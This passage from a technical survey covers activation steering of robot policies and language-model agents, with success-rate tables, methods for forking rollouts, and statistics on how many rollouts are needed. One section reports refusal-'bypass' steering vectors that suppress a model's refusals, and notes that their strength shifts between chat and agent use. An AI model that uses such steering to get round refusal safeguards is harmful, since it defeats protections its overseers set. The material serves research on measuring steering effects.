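| Nine gripper tasks, Fast-WAM | 69.3% | 69.6% | 78.6% |
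| Nine tasks with dexterous hands, π0.5 | 62.3% | 65.3% | 71.9% |
| Nine tasks with dexterous hands, Fast-WAM | 23.3% | 23.9% | 26.8% |
| Three tasks on a real robot, π0.5 | 31.1% | 21.1% | 52.2% |

Each simulated task had 200 test rollouts, and the real-robot figures come from 90 rollouts per method. SteerAct's gains over the unedited models are unlikely to be due to chance. COAST did much worse here than in the study by Miao and colleagues, where even the version without failures raised π0.5's success on the long LIBERO tasks by 20 points. The tasks and the state of training differed, so this isn't a direct replication, but COAST's large gains may not carry over to other settings.

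Choosing when to edit seems to matter more than choosing the strength. On the nine gripper tasks, SteerAct with a fixed strength of 1 still reached 75.8%, keeping 6.8 points of the full method's 8.7-point gain. On another set of eight tasks, the unedited π0.5 succeeded in 23.6% of rollouts and SteerAct in 36.1%. Without the two conditions, SteerAct edited all the time and succeeded in only 22.4%, no better than the unedited model. Starting the edit after a fixed 10 or 20 decisions gave less than 25%.

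The edit's location also matters, but the two groups disagree about which is best. Miao and colleagues edit the action expert because they believe the model loses useful information there. Zhou and colleagues had more success editing the part that processes the images and the instruction. On the real robot, this edit reached 52.2%, compared with 33.3% for the same method in the action expert. They used a single feature in both places, so a filter that acts on many directions might still work better in the action expert.

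SteerAct measures the same feature activation that it edits, and after each edit it records the edited value in the history. The edits can therefore make the history resemble a successful rollout even if the robot is still holding the wrong object. The higher success rates show that this doesn't happen often enough to cancel the benefit. A separate check, for example from the camera image, would show when it happens.

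### What the feedback costs

The extra computation is small. The learned controller on OpenVLA added about 12% to the time per step, and SteerAct added about 8% with π0.5. Training is more demanding. Babu and colleagues trained a separate network for each task, and Das and colleagues trained one for each behaviour. Both groups used simulators, where a network can learn from crashes without damaging a robot. Without a good simulator, one would have to train the controller on the robot itself, or train it in a poor simulator and hope that it still works on the robot.

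SteerAct and COAST avoid this training, but they need examples of failure. SteerAct requires at least two failed rollouts per task to select a feature. If a policy fails only 5% of the time, 24 ordinary rollouts have a 66% chance of including fewer than two failures. These methods are therefore easiest to use on policies that still fail often.

None of the four methods comes with a proof that the edited system is stable. Das and colleagues state that their limits on the edits don't provide one. A controller can work well in one situation and fail in another because the same edit can affect the action differently. Suppose a policy's own multiplier is 0.9 and feedback with K = 1.5 changes it to −0.6, so deviations fade. In a state where the edit moves the robot twice as far, the multiplier becomes 0.9 − 3 = −2.1, and each correction more than doubles the error. If the test rollouts never reach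 such a state, their success rate won't reveal the problem.

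## Can the effect on a whole trajectory be predicted from single steps?

The effect on a whole trajectory can be only partly predicted from single steps. Recordings of unedited rollouts are enough to estimate how often an edited agent will leave the original path and where it will first do so. But they can't show what happens next if the new action leads to a state that the unedited agent never visits.

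The estimate needs one extra forward pass per recorded state. Suppose the unedited agent took action a in state s. If both agents use the same random draw, mapped to actions so that they agree as often as possible, the edited agent repeats this action with probability

min(1, π_α(a | s) / π(a | s)).

Multiplying these numbers along a recorded rollout gives the chance that the edited agent repeats the whole rollout. In the five-square corridor, adding 20 points to "sideways" on every square makes about 59% of rollouts depart from their unedited versions. The first departure comes on square 1 in 20% of rollouts, square 2 in 16%, square 3 in 13% and square 4 in 10%.

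The edit sends an extra 20% of rollouts through the side door on square 3, not 13%, because some agents first bump into a wall on square 1 or 2 and take the door later. A researcher could still calculate the chance of this happening because the recordings cover every square, but couldn't do so if the first new action led somewhere unrecorded.

Suppose a robot walks ten steps down a hall to reach a goal behind a door that is locked half the time. The hall has side doors, but the robot never uses them, so every recorded state is in the hall. An edit then gives it a 10% chance of taking a side door at each step. In one building the side doors lead to the goal by another route, and in another they open onto stairs, where the robot falls.

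| Building | Edited rollouts that leave the hall | Success, unedited | Success, edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side doors lead to the goal | 65% | 50% | 83% |
| Side doors lead to stairs | 65% | 50% | 17% |

Any test on the recorded states gives the same result in both buildings.

If the unedited agent has some chance of taking every action the edited agent might take, a researcher can estimate the edited agent's average outcome by reweighting the unedited agent's rollouts. Each rollout's weight is the product of π_α(a | s) / π(a | s) over its steps. The environment's factors cancel because they are the same for both policies, so the mean of the weighted outcomes is an unbiased estimate. But the weights soon become very unequal as the number of steps grows. Suppose an agent chooses between two equally likely actions 100 times, and the edit changes the probabilities to 60% and 40%. The weighted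 estimate is then roughly as precise as one from a fiftieth as many rollouts of the edited agent. If the edit changes the probabilities to 70% and 30%, the fraction is about one in 2.8 million.

### Forking a rollout

To separate the effect of one changed action from the effect of everything that follows, a researcher can run the unedited agent up to some state, save that state, and continue from it three times with the same random seed:

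- without the edit,
- with the edit for one step only,
- with the edit until the end.

| After one edited step | With the edit throughout | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The agent returns to its path | The agent stays close to its path | The agent or the environment corrects even a held edit |
| The agent returns to its path | The outcome changes | The effect depends on repeated pushes, or the edit weakens recovery |
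| The outcome changes | The outcome changes | The fork is at a branch point, or the dynamics are chaotic |

The saved state has to be complete. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) forks rollouts in a simulated physics world, and its snapshots include how long objects have been touching as well as their positions and velocities, because many levels require sustained contact. For an edited policy, the snapshot also needs the network's memory and any commands left over from the current chunk. It is useful to run the unedited branch twice, because if the two copies differ, the edit isn't the only cause of differences between the edited and unedited branches.

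For each fork, the researcher should record when the branches first diverge, how far apart they are later, and how each one ends. If the agent chooses among a few discrete moves, the branches diverge at the first step where their moves differ. If it outputs real-valued commands, the definition of divergence needs a threshold, such as 1 cm. The later distance should be compared with a baseline, such as the distance between unedited branches run with different seeds.

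The outcome should include more than whether the task succeeds. *Beyond Task Success* (Mai, Zhu and Do, 2026) compared seven robot policies on simulated tasks. Cosmos Policy succeeded in 98.0% of rollouts and π0.5 in 96.6%, but π0.5 moved objects unrelated to the task about 40 times as far.

Researchers already fork the runs of language-model agents, though they usually change the agent's input instead of its activations. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) removes one of the ten documents a search agent receives at some step, then replays the run from there. It concludes that a document's usefulness on its own doesn't predict its effect on a multi-step search.

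*SocioVerse2* (2026), a framework for simulated societies, attributes the whole difference between two branches of a fork to the intervention, since the branches share the same history and seed. That is reasonable for one pair in a deterministic program, but an edit that makes a robot drop a cup with one seed may have no effect with another. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) cautions that a fork doesn't establish a cause by itself and that a study still needs repeats and stated assumptions.

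### Why shared seeds stop helping

A shared seed removes differences due to chance only while both branches face the same situations. Suppose the random number for step 40 determines whether a cup slips from the robot's fingers in one branch. If the robot's hand is still empty at that step in the other branch, the same number has no comparable effect.

When a program draws random numbers one after another, the two branches can stop matching even sooner, because one extra draw in one branch shifts all its later numbers. *Twin Rollouts* (2026) avoids this by assigning the random numbers to time steps. A gust of wind that comes at step 40 in one branch then also comes at step 40 in the other, though it may hit the two robots in different places.

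Sharing seeds is most useful when many pairs never separate. Suppose the unedited agent succeeds in 60 of 100 rollouts and the edited one in 52. With different seeds, this 8-point difference would be well within the 14-point margin of error. Now suppose the rollouts are paired by seed and only 12 pairs differ in outcome, with the edited agent doing worse in ten and better in two. If the edit had no overall effect, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 4% of the time.

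In a chaotic environment, the outcomes within each pair might be unrelated. We would then expect about 50 pairs to differ, with the edited agent doing worse in 29 and better in 21. That is little evidence of an effect, even though the success rates are the same as before.

### How many rollouts are enough?

When each rollout either succeeds or fails, the 95% margin of error for the success rate is approximately

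1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n),

where p is the true rate and n the number of rollouts. With 50 rollouts and a true rate of 50%, the margin is about 14 points in each direction, so both 18 and 32 successes would be unsurprising. For an 80% chance of detecting a change from 50% to 70%, each condition needs about 90 independent rollouts. A change to 60% needs about 390, and a change to 55% about 1,600.

Rollouts from the same start state may not be independent. If 50 rollouts come from five start states, and all rollouts from the same state end the same way, the experiment has only five independent observations. Adding forks at the same point has a similar limit. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) forks the runs of software engineering agents at four steps. Sampling two alternatives at each step instead of one improved the signal-to-noise ratio by 21%, compared with the 41% expected if sampling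 were the only source of noise. Spreading forks over more states and start positions may therefore be a better use of the same computing time.

An average effect also depends on which rollouts are included. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) replayed recorded runs of language-model agents, inserted a guiding message at one step and let the agents finish, repeating this for every step except the last. A run that already has the full score cannot improve, and all four methods of guidance lowered the average score of successful runs.

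Suppose an edit ruins 20% of the rollouts that would have succeeded and rescues 20% of those that would have failed. If the unedited agent succeeds half the time, the success rate doesn't change. If it succeeds 90% of the time, the rate falls to 74%, and if it succeeds 10% of the time, the rate rises to 26%. Paired forks would show how many rollouts were ruined and how many were rescued, which can't be recovered from the success rates alone.

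A mean distance can also mislead, because it can fall between two groups of rollouts, as it did for the robot hand that passed the post on one side in some rollouts and on the other side in the rest. A plot with one point per pair of branches would show both groups.

### Does steering tuned in chat keep its effect in an agent?

People who steer language models usually choose the steering strength from single chat answers, and may then use the same strength in an agent that calls tools over many turns. Tests inside agents also often measure only the next decision. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) observes that the steering methods it surveys were tested on choices between two options, such as whether to call a tool, or on swaps between two given tools.

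*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) took a steering vector from coding tasks and applied it at 200 decision points in long, simulated telecom support conversations. Adding the vector produced a tool call on 70.0% of turns where the model would have written text, and removing it suppressed 36.7% of tool calls. A random vector of the same length changed at most 1.5% of decisions. The vector works in a new context, but the test doesn't show whether the customers' problems were solved more or less often.

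In *Present but Rescaled*, Pinto (2026) compared chat and agents by giving each model the same items as plain chat and as a ReAct episode, which alternates between written reasoning, tool calls and tool results. He compared the steering vectors with random vectors of the same length. He also recomputed activations for the whole transcript at every turn, so that those stored during earlier turns couldn't affect the results.

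His measure was the ratio

T = change in behaviour in the agent / change in behaviour in chat.

A vector that makes Qwen2.5-7B refuse fewer requests had a T of 1.45 (95% interval 1.20 to 1.78), so its effect was stronger in the agent than in chat. T was 2.00 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.43 for Yi-1.5-9B. In three model families, the vector reached the agent's late layers at 83% to 116% of its strength in chat, so weakening before those layers couldn't explain these differences. Removing the refusal direction from the activations, instead of adding a vector, gave a T of 0.93, with an interval that included 1. Pinto traced the change to the ReAct format because it appeared before the model had read any tool result.

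In *Present but Rescaled*, Pinto measured each T at a single steering strength and concluded that some models amplify steering when run as agents and others weaken it. His follow-up, *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026), overturns this conclusion. When he varied the strength, every model for which he recalculated T amplified the vector at some strengths and weakened it at others.

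For example, suppose an edit of strength α has an effect of 1 / (1 + e^(m − α)), where m is the strength that produces half the full effect. Let m be 10 in chat and 6 in the agent. At a strength of 8, the effect is 12% in chat and 88% in the agent, so T is 7.4. At a strength of 12, the effects are 88% and almost 100%, so T is 1.1. T varies widely with strength even though the two curves have the same shape and maximum.

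Pinto therefore compares the half-effect strengths. "Bypass" vectors suppress refusals and "induce" vectors produce them. Each case has about 200 items, and each model has its own scale of strength.

| Model and vector | Half-effect strength, chat | Half-effect strength, agent | Agent as a share of chat | Range of T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, induce | 4.8 | 5.9 | 121% | 0.07–1.11 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, induce | 17.8 | 17.5 | 99% | 0.91–2.01 |
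| OLMo-2-7B, bypass | 17.9 | 12.4 | 69% | 0.59–3.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, induce | 33.0 | 20.6 | 63% | 0.84–10.05 |
| Gemma-3-12B, induce | 2,320 | 1,434 | 62% | not calculated |
| Qwen2.5-7B, bypass | 17.0 | 6.2 | 36% | 0.87–2.61 |

In four of the six cases, the agent needed clearly less steering than the chat model. Only Llama needed more, and that result is no longer statistically clear when the highest steering strengths are left out. Pinto excluded two further cases because the measurements were unreliable. In one of them, the agent's text was incoherent at the strengths that determined the result.

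Smaller activations in the agent can't explain why steering was weaker there in Llama. Activations in the agent are 86% to 91% as long as in chat, so the same vector is relatively larger, which would make steering stronger in every model. Pinto also tried to predict the shift in advance. His predictor had ranked the shifts perfectly in up to five earlier cases, but it predicted the wrong direction for Gemma-3-12B, the first new model he tried it on.

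The results are good evidence that a steering strength chosen in chat can be far too high or too low for an agent, but weaker evidence about the cause. The chat prompt included an instruction to comply and the agent prompt didn't, and Pinto planned but didn't run an experiment that would change only the ReAct format. The tools were dummies with fixed replies, so the study measures how a new format changes steering but hardly tests the consequences of the agent's actions.

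### Comparing two conditions at the same states

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) show the uses and limits of comparisons at matched states in *Encoded but Not in Control*. In each scene, they asked a robot policy for a different object from the one it had learned to pick up there. They changed the policy's instruction rather than its activations, but the same design works for activation edits.

Each of four policies was recorded in one successful rollout with the original instruction. At every point in the recording where the policy had planned new movements, it planned them again with a changed instruction but the same images, robot position and random noise. The robot never carried out these new movements.

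The instruction affected the planned movements. Naming an object that wasn't in the scene changed them least, naming another object in the scene changed them more, and a random sentence generally changed them most. But in rollouts, the robots still went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials.

Does the size of the change at single steps at least predict the damage to the original task? The table gives the share of rollouts that completed that task, with the instructions ordered by how much they changed the planned movements.

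| Instruction | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 | FastWAM | LingBot-VA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.2% | 98.5% | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Random nouns | 96.6% | 94.4% | 92.6% | 83.4% |
| Another object in the scene | 69.5% | 90.9% | 95.0% | 84.4% |
| Random sentence | 64.9% | 52.8% | 87.0% | 49.2% |

For π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, the order is the same in both tests. For the other two policies, the middle rows swap, but the random sentence still does the most damage. The match is only rough, because the random nouns also replaced the name of the basket. Single steps gave a useful ranking of the damage here but didn't show which object the robot would take. One reason is that Jiang and colleagues measured the size of the change, not whether it pointed towards the new object.

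Because the states are matched, only the instruction can explain a difference in the planned movements. But the comparison covers only states from a successful rollout with the original instruction. If a changed instruction moved the hand slightly towards the new object, the robot's response to the next image might strengthen or cancel that movement, and the matched comparison wouldn't show either effect. As in earlier robot tests, a graded change in commands doesn't have to produce a graded change in the result.

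### Can a simulator, a world model or an alarm replace the rollouts?

A simulator can restore the same state repeatedly, which is hardly possible after a real robot spills a drink. But small errors in the simulator can add up over many steps, just as the effects of an edit can. Suppose a deviation shrinks by 3% per step in reality but by 5% in the simulator. If each step also adds 0.01, the deviation levels off at 0.33 in reality and at 0.20 in the simulator. At a deviation of 0.20, the simulator's prediction for the next step is wrong by only 0.004, so a test of single-step predictions could easily miss the error.

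A learned world model is a network that predicts what the agent will observe after an action. In *Twin Rollouts*, a video model generates both branches of a fork, and a simulator forked at the same moment provides the ground truth. Each predicted frame becomes part of the input for the next one, so errors can compound too. An edit makes compounding more likely if it takes the agent to situations that are rare in the model's training data.

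Some robot policies contain a world model and use it to predict the future before they act. Mai and colleagues found that these policies often need much more computation than ordinary VLA models. An edit to shared layers could also distort the predicted future, much as it could distort the values in Leela's search.

Failure predictors use a policy's activations during a rollout to estimate whether it will fail. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) trained one on SAE features from an early layer of OpenVLA, averaged over 40 steps. The unedited policy completed 51.6% of 500 rollouts on ten long tasks.

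A warning is useful only if the robot can still succeed. Rogers and colleagues therefore restored saved simulator states and let the policy continue from them to estimate its chance of success. They define the *point of no return* as the first tested state from which this estimate stays at 10% or less. Before this point, the predictor scored a failing rollout higher than a successful one in about 71% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

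| Alarm threshold | Successful rollouts with a false alarm | Failures with an alarm in time | Median warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) reports 99.1% for π0.5, using the same kind of comparison. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Ahmed and colleagues train their alarm on the part of a failed rollout after the robot has dropped the object or fallen behind schedule, when failure is easier to recognise.

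Both groups designed their predictors for unedited policies, and we know of no test on steered ones. An edit could change the score without changing how well the robot is doing, as with SteerAct, which reads the same feature that it edits. Ahmed and colleagues' alarm has this weakness because it adds up how long certain features have been active.

Rogers and colleagues' predictor may avoid this problem because it reads the image tokens at an early layer. An edit in a later layer can't alter those activations in the same forward pass, so they change only when the camera images do. But the predictor has learned which situations lead to failure for the *unedited* policy. If an edit weakens the policy's ability to recover, the robot may fail from situations that used to be harmless. Retraining the predictor on the edited policy would solve this, but it would require the rollouts that the predictor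 was supposed to replace.
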